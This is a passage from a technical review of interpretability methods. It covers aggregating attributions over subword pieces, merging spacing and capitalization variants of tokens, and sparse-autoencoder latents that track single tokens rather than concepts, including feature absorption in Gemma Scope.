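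*CASPER* (2025), a search system for scientific papers, uses both rules. It takes the maximum for ordinary vocabulary entries, since one strong match shows that a term is relevant, and the sum for research concepts, which matter more when they recur throughout a paper. It also takes the logarithm of each activation before summing, which favours widespread latents. In the 13-token example, the word latent scores $\log(1+6) = 1.95$, while the tone latent scores $10\log(1+1) = 6.93$. *Latent Terms* instead takes the square root after summing, which narrows the tone latent's lead.

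The last token shows what the model still represents at the end of a text. This is useful for comparing whole sentences, but it is a poor test of whether a latent responded to a word in the middle. That limitation affects how to interpret Karne's main result, which concerns latents whose labels describe a topic and which were active for a sentence in both English and Russian. At the deepest layer tested, these latents were inactive for 30.1% of the Serbian versions, compared with 7.3% of English paraphrases. Karne concludes that the labels overstate what the latents detect in less common languages.

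However, all these activations come from the last token. One sentence about diabetic mice ends with "he added", and a latent labelled "mice" was active at the end of the English version but not at the end of the version in one of the Serbian scripts. The latent may still have fired at the Serbian word for mice. Some misses could therefore mean that the model had stopped representing the topic by the end of the sentence, rather than that the latent fails to recognize it in Serbian. Encoding each token first and then taking each latent's maximum over the sentence would help separate the two explanations.

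### What whole-text results leave open about split words

Almost all of this evidence comes from pooling over whole texts, so it can't simply be applied to the pieces of a word. Last-token pooling works for sentences, but the last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, so this doesn't show that the last piece is the right place to read a word. Summing works in search when a topic recurs across many words, but the pieces of a single word are not independent mentions of a topic.

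Karne's data give some evidence that splitting has little effect on the last token of a sentence. The same Serbian text takes about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and about 2.0 in Latin letters. The difference in token count between the two versions of a sentence explained only 3% of the variation in their overlap. But the latents at the last token can be stable even if those at the pieces of individual words are not.

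*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* is a rare study that pools within words. It keeps the leftmost piece, partly because averaging could dilute the latents that indicate a word's class with those of later pieces. This is a fair objection to the mean, but it doesn't favor the first piece over the last, since averaging would equally dilute a latent that fires only at the last piece. The study doesn't compare the two. Its classifiers recognized most word classes well, but this is weak evidence for using the leftmost piece, because every pooling rule gives the same result for a one-token word and the words before a noun or verb often reveal its class.

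One could test pooling rules directly by splitting whole-token words by hand, as Busigin and Pinter did with "table", and measuring how well each rule recovers the intact token's active latents from "ta" and "ble". Suppose the intact word activates latents A, B, C and D, while "ta" activates E and F, and "ble" activates A, B, C and G. The last piece shares three latents with the intact word out of five active in either, an overlap of 0.60. Taking the maximum over both pieces adds E and F, which lowers the overlap to three out of seven, or 0.43. The sum and the mean activate the same latents as the maximum, so distinguishing these three rules would also require comparing activation strengths.

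## How spaces and capitals give one word many tokens

Combining the pieces of a word doesn't merge variants of the word that differ only in a leading space or capitalization. The same word can therefore still appear several times in a list of results, with part of its total in each entry.

### What a space or a capital changes

A leading space alone can change how many pieces a word is split into. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, show that a GPT tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one. The plural becomes " diction" and "aries" after a space, and "d", "iction" and "aries" without one. These four forms and the misspelling "dicionary" use eight different tokens. Counting misspellings and inflected forms, they roughly estimate that a word this long would have over 200 tokenizations in a large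 corpus, many of which share no tokens.

Capitals have a similar effect. The tables that Dillitzer and colleagues compiled for words standing alone show how much depends on the model:

| Word as written | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | running | running | running |
| Running | Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN, NING | RUNNING | RUN, NING |
| unbelievably | un, belie, vably | un, bel, iev, ably | un, bel, iev, ably |
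| Unbelievably | Un, belie, vably | Un, bel, iev, ably | Un, bel, iev, ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY | UN, BEL, IEV, AB, LY | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |

An initial capital changes only the first piece of "unbelievably", so the last piece is the same token in "Unbelievably". Full capitals change every piece and usually add more pieces. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 split the capitalized words differently, so a list of variants made for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

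Punctuation adds further variants. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals and preceding characters, which GPT-4 encodes using 22 distinct tokens in total. At the start of a text, the word becomes "str", "aw" and "berry". After an opening bracket, the first token is "(str". After a single quotation mark, the tokens are "'s", "tr", "aw" and "berry", probably because the tokenizer treats "'s" as the ending of a word like "it's". In both cases one token covers the punctuation mark and the start of the word, so no aggregation rule can separate the mark's score from that of the letters.

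### How much of a vocabulary consists of variants

Land and Meister (2026) point out that a word can have up to six whole-word entries: lowercase, initial capital and full capitals, each with and without a leading space. They looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, the vocabulary GPT-4 uses. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 in all six. Another 5,178 words in the vocabulary are a single token either only with the leading space or only without it, and are split into two or more pieces in the other form.

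In tokenizers trained with the usual leading-space rule on English, German, Finnish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, entries that differ from another entry only by a leading space took up 18–39% of the vocabulary. For English with BPE, the share was 25%, and entries that differ only in capitalization took up 37%. Some entries count toward both shares, so the two can't be added. In Arabic, which has no capital letters, the capitalization share was 2%.

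In an earlier paper, *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 35% of vocabulary entries were near duplicates in Llama 1 and 2, 43% in GPT-4 and 46% in Claude 2.1. These percentages aren't comparable with Land and Meister's, because Schäfer and colleagues also treat a plural ending in "s" as a duplicate and count only the surplus entries, whereas Land and Meister count both members of a pair.

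### Variants in a ranked list of predictions

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and an analyst reads off the most likely next tokens (the figures are invented).

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " London" | 0.25 |
| " Paris" | 0.22 |
| "Paris" | 0.11 |
| " paris" | 0.04 |
| " PARIS" | 0.03 |

" London" comes first, yet the four forms of "Paris" have a combined probability of 0.40. Since the model can produce only one next token, the probabilities of different tokens add. If $V(w)$ is the set of variants of word $w$, then

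$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_{v \in V(w)} p(v \mid x).$$

London has variants too, and they may be further down the list. The five tokens account for 0.65, so other tokens share the remaining 0.35. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for multiple-choice questions. Unlisted forms can't change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Here the remaining 0.35 is larger than the gap of 0.15, so unlisted forms could change the winner. The analyst should look up the probabilities of "London", " london" and " LONDON" before concluding that the model favours Paris.

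*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) first described the problem, for whole answers. A model splits probability between synonyms such as "computer" and "PC", so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. The paper adjusted each answer's score for how likely it was in that kind of task to begin with. Variants in spacing and capitalization are easier to deal with because an analyst can list them all, which is impossible for synonyms.

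The sum is correct only if each entry is the complete word. If the tokenizer splits " PARIS" into " PAR" and "IS", the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of the two pieces before adding the result to the probabilities of the other variants. Strictly, each variant also needs the correction for the chance that the word continues, as " Paris" does in "Parisian".

Logarithms have to come after the addition. To explain why the model favoured Paris in any form, the target is the logarithm of the total probability, and its gradient is a weighted average of the variants' gradients:

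$$\nabla \log \sum_{v} p_v = \sum_{v} \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u} p_u}\, \nabla \log p_v .$$

The weights in the example are 0.55, 0.275, 0.10 and 0.075. With integrated gradients the weights change along the path from the baseline, so it is simplest to use the logarithm of the total as the output from the start.

Explaining only one variant of a word can make a formatting effect look like evidence for or against the answer. Suppose a phrase in the prompt affects only whether the answer begins with a space. Without the phrase, " Paris" has a probability of 0.32 and "Paris" 0.01. With it, the probabilities are 0.22 and 0.11. If we score the phrase by the change in log-probability, it gets −0.37 for " Paris", as if it were evidence against the answer, and +2.40 for "Paris". Its score for the two variants combined is zero, because their total probability is 0.33 in both cases.

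### Capitals in a comparison of two prompts

An analyst might compare "unbelievably dull" with "UNBELIEVABLY dull" to see whether emphasis matters. In Llama-3, the capitals move "dull" three positions later, so attribution patching would compare "dull" with a fragment of the capitalized word. Removing a word can also change how the next word is tokenized. Deleting "Absolutely" and the space after it from "Absolutely terrible film" turns " terrible" into "terrible", which may be a different token or several tokens.

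Lowercasing a text changes its token count much less than putting it in full capitals. In prompts that averaged 202 tokens for the model Qwen2.5-7B, Dillitzer and colleagues found that full capitals added 7.7%, or about 16 tokens, while lowercase reduced the count by less than 0.1%. Despite this small average change, lowercasing can still change how individual words are tokenized.

The model may also respond to the capitals themselves. Dillitzer and colleagues put the correct answer's text in capitals, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and found that the attention on the answer rose by 2.06 percentage points. In a subset of sentences chosen so that the capitals didn't affect the split, it rose by 0.54 points. They conclude that the effect doesn't depend on tokenization. The second figure does show that some of it remains, but because it is so much smaller, the extra pieces may account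 for a good part of the first. The two figures come from different sets of text, so the size of that part is uncertain. (The paper describes the token IDs in the subset as unchanged too, which can't be literally true of text whose capitals have changed.)

An analyst who isn't studying capitalization should keep it the same in both prompts. If it has to vary, comparing only words that split into the same number of pieces in both forms removes the misalignment, but not the model's response to the capitals.

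### A procedure for merging variants

The following steps turn token results from running text into one result per word:

1. Join the pieces of each word, using the original text to find where words begin and end, and combine their values with a stated aggregation rule.
2. Strip the space marker and any attached punctuation, such as the bracket in "(str".
3. Fold case, so that "Terrible" and "TERRIBLE" both become "terrible".
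4. Add up the values of all entries that are now identical, and add up their numbers of occurrences.
5. Keep the unmerged table, with the value and the number of occurrences for each variant.

The pieces have to be joined first because the space marker helps show where a word starts. Without the marker, the pronoun "he" looks the same as the "he" at the end of "breathe", an example from Schäfer and colleagues.

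A token without a leading space can still start a word. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a study of how language models respond to different kinds of token, classifies a token as a word start if it consists of a space followed by letters. Other tokens made of letters are word parts or word ends, depending on what follows. This works for most running text, but it classifies "the" straight after a quotation mark as a word end, although it is a whole word. When a token has no leading space, checking the character before it is more reliable. The token continues a word if that character is a letter, and starts one if it is a quotation mark, a bracket or a line break.

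The fourth step needs to weight each mean by its number of occurrences. If " terrible" has a mean score of 0.10 over 90 occurrences and "Terrible" has a mean of 0.50 over 10, the merged mean is 0.14, whereas a simple average of the two means would give 0.30. Readers would also need the unmerged table to see that the word counts for far more at the start of a sentence, perhaps because reviewers often open with their verdict.

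### When variants should stay separate

Folding case merges "US" with "us" and the company "Apple" with the fruit. Suppose a classifier sorts news stories by subject, and over the whole corpus "Apple" scores +0.60 for the label "technology" while "apple" scores −0.50. The merged score of +0.10 makes the word look unimportant, even though the model relies on both forms, in opposite directions. Lowercasing only the first word of each sentence keeps most names intact, but it gets "Apple prices rose" wrong if the story is about the company. For a few important words, reading the sentences is the safest way to decide whether to merge their forms.

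In code, tokens that differ only in spaces or capitals should usually stay separate. In Python, `True` is a built-in value, while `true` is an ordinary name that the programmer may not have defined. Leading spaces also matter, because indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a function. The test based on the previous character also fails on names such as `getName`, where "Name" follows a letter but is arguably a separate word.

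Even ordinary variants of a word are not interchangeable to a language model. Schäfer and colleagues trained small models, mostly of about 100 million parameters, on a vocabulary in which every entry had an artificial twin. They chose between the twins at random each time, so both meant exactly the same thing. The vectors learned for the twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with only about 0.4 for real pairs such as "now" and "Now".

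They then merged the real pairs before training. If the variants had been equivalent, the models should have improved slightly, because each entry would have had more examples to learn from. Instead, they got worse, by as much as if they had trained on 5–10% less data. When the researchers merged only spaces, only capitals or only plurals, adding a learned vector that marked the merged forms recovered most of the loss, so the models had evidently been using the distinction.

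Merging entries in a results table is less drastic, since the model still receives the original tokens. But the experiment is a good reason to check that a word's variants have similar scores before reporting one number for all of them.

### Tallies of word importance over a corpus

Counting a word's variants separately can change which word ranks as most important to a classifier. Suppose "terrible" contributes 0.10 to the label "negative" every time it appears, and it appears 60 times in mid-sentence and 40 times at the start of a sentence. If " terrible" and "Terrible" are counted separately, their totals are 6.0 and 4.0, so "boring" ranks first with 7.0. If they are merged, "terrible" ranks first with 10.0.

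The basic method for such tallies is a few years old. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, wanted to compare two classifiers, one built on DistilRoBERTa and one on GPT-2, by the topics that influenced them. They computed SHAP values for tokens and added up the values of each word's pieces. If $v_{ij}$ is the resulting score of the $j$th word in text $i$, the importance of word $w$ over the corpus is

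$$g_w = C(w) \sum_{i} \sum_{j:\, x_{ij} = w} |v_{ij}| .$$

With $C(w) = 1$, this is a sum over the word's occurrences. For their main results, Havaldar and colleagues used an average instead, setting $C(w)$ to one over the number of occurrences. In their illustration, "tasty" scores 0.73 and 1.29, so its average is 1.01. The absolute value is taken after the pieces of each occurrence are added but before the occurrences are combined, so only pieces within the same occurrence can cancel. The condition $x_{ij} = w$ requires identical strings, so an analyst who wants "Tasty" to count as "tasty" has to fold case first.

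Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) explain in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* why neither choice of $C(w)$ is satisfactory. Attribution scores are noisy, so under a plain sum a frequent word like "the" can accumulate enough noise to rank highly. An average favours words that appear once and happen to matter there.

Their own method works with anchors. A word is an anchor in a text if the classifier nearly always keeps its decision as long as that word stays in place while others change. Let $A^+_w$ be the number of times $w$ is an anchor and $A^-_w$ the number of times it isn't. The score compares the word's share of all anchors with its share of everything else:

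$$q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{A^+_w}{\sum_u A^+_u} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big) \frac{A^-_w}{\sum_u A^-_u},$$

where $\alpha$ is the assumed probability that a detected anchor is genuine. The table uses invented counts from a corpus with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 other words, and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5.

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Average | Score $q_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
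| "the" | 50 | 6,000 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| "refund" | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| "plinth" | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The plain count ranks "the" first, the average ranks "plinth" first, and Mor and colleagues' score ranks "refund" first and "the" second.

Leaving variants unmerged makes the average less reliable, because each variant is rarer than the word as a whole. A single "REFUND" that happened to be an anchor would get the maximum average of 1.00 and rank above "refund". Merging the variants first would add that one occurrence to the other 50 and hardly change the word's average.

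### Tokenizers that give variants a common form

Land and Meister propose removing most of the duplication before training. Their tokenizer puts a boundary marker on both sides of every word and drops a single space between two markers. With "|" as the marker, "the cat" becomes `|the||cat|`. To recover the text, the tokenizer turns each pair of adjacent markers into a space and deletes the remaining markers. A word straight after a quotation mark also gets a marker on each side, so "the" is the same string, `|the|`, whether it follows a space or a quotation mark.

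Capitals get a similar treatment. One special code stands for an initial capital and another for full capitals, and the word is stored in lowercase, so "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can all use the entry `|ash|`. An attribution method would give the capitalization its own score if the code remained a separate token, but it often won't, because training can merge the code with a common word into a new entry. In the English BPE tokenizer with boundary markers, adding the codes reduced the share of entries that differ only in capitalization from 35.8% to 33.6%, whereas the markers eliminated all leading-space duplicates. Words with mixed capitals, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", stay as they are.

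The best version of the scheme needed about as many tokens for the same text as the ordinary tokenizer. Land and Meister also trained language models of 298 million parameters with it and measured how many bits they needed to predict each byte of text. Every version they tested did better than the ordinary tokenizer by up to 1% in English and up to 1.7% in Russian, but none made a significant difference in Korean. The improvement may come from the markers showing where words begin and end, rather than from removing duplicates. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

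The markers also create new variants, so a fragment can have up to four entries, depending on whether it has a marker on the left, the right, both sides or neither. This is partly an advantage for an analyst, because the token itself shows whether it begins or ends a word.

Earlier designs treated every space as a token or moved capitalization into separate codes, but according to Land and Meister, few modern language models have adopted them. Anthropic's Claude may be an exception, since Land and Meister based their scheme on outsiders' attempts to reconstruct its tokenizer.

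Rabe and colleagues keep the ordinary tokenizer but average each token's usual embedding with one computed from its first 16 bytes, which gives the model direct information about spelling. In models of up to about 800 million parameters, the gain was equivalent to about 8% of the training compute. This method may help a model connect "apple" with the ten other entries for the word that Rabe and colleagues found in GPT-4's vocabulary, but those entries remain separate, so an analyst would still have to merge their results.

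## Sparse-autoencoder latents that follow a token instead of a concept

Merging variants in a results table assumes that each entry measures the same thing. This can be false for SAE latents, because the latent for a concept may not activate on one frequent word while a separate latent for that word does. An analyst who checks only the concept's latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect the word with the concept.

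### Why a frequent token gets its own latent

An SAE trains on activation vectors from every position in a large corpus, so frequent tokens supply far more examples than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that the vector at a position tends to resemble the one the model produces for the same token without context, even in late layers. The SAE can therefore remove much of its total error by giving frequent tokens their own latents, while rarer tokens share latents with similar ones. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common tokens. Of the first 21 latents at layer 8, which they classified by hand, nine were for single tokens, including "told" and the fragment "Ste".

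The sparsity penalty can then lead such a latent to take over part of a broader concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the penalty in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for everything else about the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector for "short" is $h = f_1 + f_2$, and the vector for any other S word is just $f_1$. Two latents reconstruct these vectors:

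$$z_1 = \max\big(0, (f_1 - \delta f_2)^\top h\big), \qquad z_2 = \max\big(0, f_2^\top h\big), \qquad \hat h = z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For "short", $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The penalty is the sum of the activations, $2 - \delta$. Full absorption halves the penalty without reducing accuracy, but the "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short".

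If "short" fills 5% of positions and other S words fill 20%, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. In their proof, the decoder vector $f_2 + \delta f_1$ can grow longer as absorption increases, whereas many SAEs fix its length at 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty under that constraint, because $z_2$ rises only to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size, since silencing one latent allows another to activate.

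Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the broader feature, its latent activated at 1.00 when that feature occurred alone, but at only 0.22 when the narrower feature was also present. The latent stopped activating once the broader feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Recording only whether a latent is active would therefore miss the cases where its activation is weakened.

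A related saving can cost individual words their latents. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families such as "fruit" with the members "apple", "banana" and "pear". They calculate when one shared latent is cheaper than separate latents for $k$ active members, if each active latent costs $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ measures how far the members differ from what they share:

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

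With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 for two active members and about 0.31 for five. So an SAE that has no latent for "pear" may still represent pears through a latent for fruit.

### The case of "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear example of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts ending with a phrase like "dog has the first letter:", using only single-token words. They trained a linear probe to predict the first letter from the activation vector at the word, then looked for latents that tracked the same letter.

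In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 tracks words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it finds with the share of its hits that are correct, is 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active there instead.

To find which latents affected the answer, the researchers set each latent's activation to zero and measured how far the score (logit) of the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. When the researchers first removed the S direction from latent 1085's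 contribution, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S information in this "short" latent rather than on another property of the word.

A list of top-activating examples wouldn't reveal this, because the examples for latent 6510 would all still be words that start with S. To find the gap, someone has to test the latent on words that should activate it.

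Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which two latents divide a concept in a recognizable way. In a layer-0 SAE, for example, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". An analyst who tests both cases will find both latents, but could not tell from the word "short" that it would be an exception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They counted a case only if the probe was right, none of the main latents for the letter activated, and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. Their rate is probably too low, because it excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. Their method also can't measure absorption after layer 17 in this model, because attention has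 by then copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, replaced the removal step with a direct measurement of each latent's contribution along the probe's direction. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this gives more consistent results across layers. Under the thresholds listed in *AbsTopK* (2025), an absorbing latent must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and supply at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe's direction.

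*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions the idea that a narrow concept sits inside a broad one. In one of its examples, a latent for "st" fires in place of the latent for "s". It describes such cases as overlaps between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, as would happen if the "st" latent also fired on "fast". Each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter's latent missed. The rate at which a letter's latent missed tokens was almost uncorrelated with the absorption rate (0.15), so to diagnose absorption, an analyst has to find what fires instead as well as show that the letter's latent is silent.

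### How many latents follow a single token

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for latents tied to one token among 3.9 million latents from six models. They used two measures, both computed from a latent's 20 top-activating tokens. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $n_{\max}$ is the number of places in the top 20 that the most frequent token fills, then

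$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{lexical purity} = \frac{n_{\max}}{20}.$$

Lexical purity merges variants of a token that differ only in case or a leading space. In practice it also merges related word forms, so one "single-token" latent covers "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Such a latent follows a word more than a token. The gap ratio, as defined, doesn't merge variants, so a latent that fired equally strongly on "short" and "SHORT" would have a gap ratio of zero and fail the test, even with a purity of 1.

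The count for GPT-2 small depends heavily on how the rules treat fragments. A "complete word" here means a token that begins with a space.

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% |

With the other thresholds unchanged, the complete-word rule cuts the share from 17.2% to 1.48%. Not all of the 3,863 latents it removes follow fragments, since some whole words also lack a leading space. The rule could also exclude a latent that represents the meaning of a split word if it fires only on the word's last piece.

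The percentages are also easy to misread because Cho and colleagues counted latents across all 12 layers but divided by the 24,576 latents in one layer. As shares of all 294,912 latents, 17.2% and 1.48% become 1.4% and 0.12%. The drop from the first figure to the second is still roughly twelvefold.

Of the 364 latents, 91% are in layer 0, before GPT-2 has done much to combine a word's pieces. In that layer, 66.5% of single-token latents follow tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% follow the 1,000 most frequent tokens. This qualifies Dooms and Wilhelm's account, because a token can evidently be too common to have its own latent. Cho and colleagues suggest that models represent very common function words mainly through context.

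### What happens when a single-token latent is removed

For their removal experiments, Cho and colleagues identified single-token latents differently, by comparing each latent's decoder vector with the model's token embeddings. A latent qualified if it matched one token much better than the next, with a gap ratio in the top 1% for its layer. This test can't measure how common such latents are, because by design it selects at most 1% of the latents in each layer.

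They then subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and recorded the change in the logit of its token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other latents with similar activations. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in the smallest Gemma model tested.

A significant effect could still be tiny. With Gemma Scope, the median fall was 0.002 in Gemma-2-2B, and the average was much larger in late layers than in early ones. Resemblance to the token's embedding may also explain part of the effect. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token latents lowered the logit by 1.9 on average, but removing the other latents most similar to the embedding lowered it by 1.3.

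The results differed between SAE families. Cho and colleagues compared the token's rank in each layer's own vector before and after removing a latent. The token stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of latents with Llama Scope, compared with 62–71% with Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope's latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents compensate when one is removed. However, the median fall in the final logit was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B (0.37) than for Gemma-2-2B, so a latent that looks redundant within its layer may still affect the output. The two families were also trained on different base models, which could explain some of the gap.

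Comparisons within one model avoid that problem. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope but by 2.72 with an SAE from another family. A claim that a latent matters for a word therefore applies only to the SAE it was tested on and has to be retested on others.

### Giving every token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm propose taking the job of representing tokens away from the latents. Their tokenized SAE adds a learned vector $v_t$ for the current token $t$ to the usual reconstruction:

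$$\hat h = W_d z + b_d + v_t .$$

Each $v_t$ starts as the activation vector that the model produces for the token alone, and training then adjusts it. The latents have to represent only what the context adds.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, while using about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each SAE by hand, from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning. Among SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, the average score was 1.7 for ordinary SAEs and 3.0 for tokenized ones, though the sample was small. The method also improved reconstruction in the larger Pythia-1.4B after only brief training.

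For a split word, the token vector at "vably" represents the fragment, so the latents there should be more likely to show what "un" and "belie" contribute. But "short" and "SHORT" still have separate token vectors, and some information can now be missing from the latents. For example, a token always starts with the same letter, so its vector could hold that fact and leave no latent for "starts with S". An analyst therefore has to examine both the token vectors and the latents. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't test whether their design reduces absorption.

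### Token injection and supposed reasoning latents

A latent can also follow a few tokens that tend to accompany a concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for latents that appear to represent reasoning. They took each latent's highest activation in 64-token passages of step-by-step reasoning and of ordinary web text, then selected the 100 latents that best separated the two, a common way to find "reasoning features".

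A latent counted as having high token dependency if its 30 most activating tokens accounted for over half of its total activation. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the selected latents met this threshold. The choice of reasoning text made a large difference. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 30% with difficult math problems and 73% with general questions.

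A latent with high token dependency can still represent a concept. For example, a latent for the months of the year would get nearly all its activation from a few dozen tokens, counting variants. The measure shows which tokens to investigate.

Ma and colleagues also tried to trigger the latents directly by inserting a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text, at the start, at random places or with some of their usual context. They measured the rise in activation in standard deviations and kept the largest result across the kinds of insertion. They classed a latent as at least somewhat token-sensitive if the rise was statistically significant and at least 0.2, and as "token-driven" if it was at least 0.8.

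In the main experiments, 45–90% of the selected latents were sensitive to inserted tokens, but only 23–66% reached the stricter level. In two Gemma 2 models, the figures were 43–56% and 1–8%, so the result varies widely between models. Choosing the largest of several effects also makes sensitivity easier to find. The test shows that a few tokens are enough to raise a latent's activation. This undermines the label "reasoning" but doesn't show that the latent ignores context.

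For 248 latents that didn't react to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had another language model write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that were meant not to. None of the latents met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. But absorption complicates the paraphrase test. If a more specific latent activates in place of the general one on some wordings, the general latent will fail the test even though the SAE still represents the concept. Ma and colleagues recognize that reasoning may be spread over many latents, and limit their conclusion to individual ones.

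### Checks on a latent's label

An analyst can find out what a latent follows by running it on several versions of the same word. The table gives the expected results for the simplest cases, where the concept is the word's meaning.

| Input | Latent for one token | Latent for a word | Latent for a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token alone, without context | Fires | Fires | Usually fires |
| Other variants of the word | Silent | Fires | Fires |
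| The word after a forced split | Silent | Fires if the model reassembles the word | Fires if the model reassembles the word |
| Synonyms | Silent | Silent | Fires |

For the first check, the input should contain only the usual start-of-text marker and the token. If the word is split into pieces, the analyst should run the whole word and its last piece separately. A latent that fires at the end of "unbelievably" but not on "vably" alone must depend on the earlier pieces.

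The analyst should test every variant of a word in otherwise similar sentences. Latent 1085 fires on both "short" and "SHORT", so it follows the word more than any single token. When a variant has several pieces, the activation at each piece is worth recording.

To force a split, such as "sh" and "ort" for "short", the analyst has to supply the token IDs directly. The SAE's layer also has to be late enough for the model to have assembled the word from its pieces. If the latent doesn't activate and the last piece's vector has low similarity to the intact word's vector, assembly probably failed, and the test provides little evidence about the latent.

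In the synonym test, a latent for brevity should also fire on "brief". For a concept like "starts with S", the equivalent test uses a varied list of other S words. A latent for either kind of concept can be expected to miss some words, and the next step is to check which other latents are active on those words.

Before reporting that a concept is absent, the analyst should add up the contributions of related latents. Adding their raw activations would be misleading, because only a small part of latent 1085's output concerns the letter S. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring contributions along the probe's direction $p$. For a set $A$ of latents with activations $z_j$ and decoder vectors $d_j$, their combined share is

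$$\frac{\sum_{j \in A} z_j\, d_j^\top p}{h^\top p}.$$

If the main latent is silent and three others supply 25%, 20% and 15% of the component along $p$ (invented figures), none reaches SAEBench's threshold of 40%, but together they supply 60%. It is hard to decide how many latents to include, since adding every active latent gives the SAE's whole reconstruction. It is best to fix the number in advance and repeat the calculation on words without the concept. For those words, comparing the numerators is safer than comparing the shares, because the denominator may be close to zero.

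Even a thorough search covers only one SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a close match in the other SAE, and some of the unmatched latents in their experiments had clear interpretations. If no combination of latents reveals a concept, a linear probe on the original activations can show whether the information is missing from the model or only from that SAE's latents.
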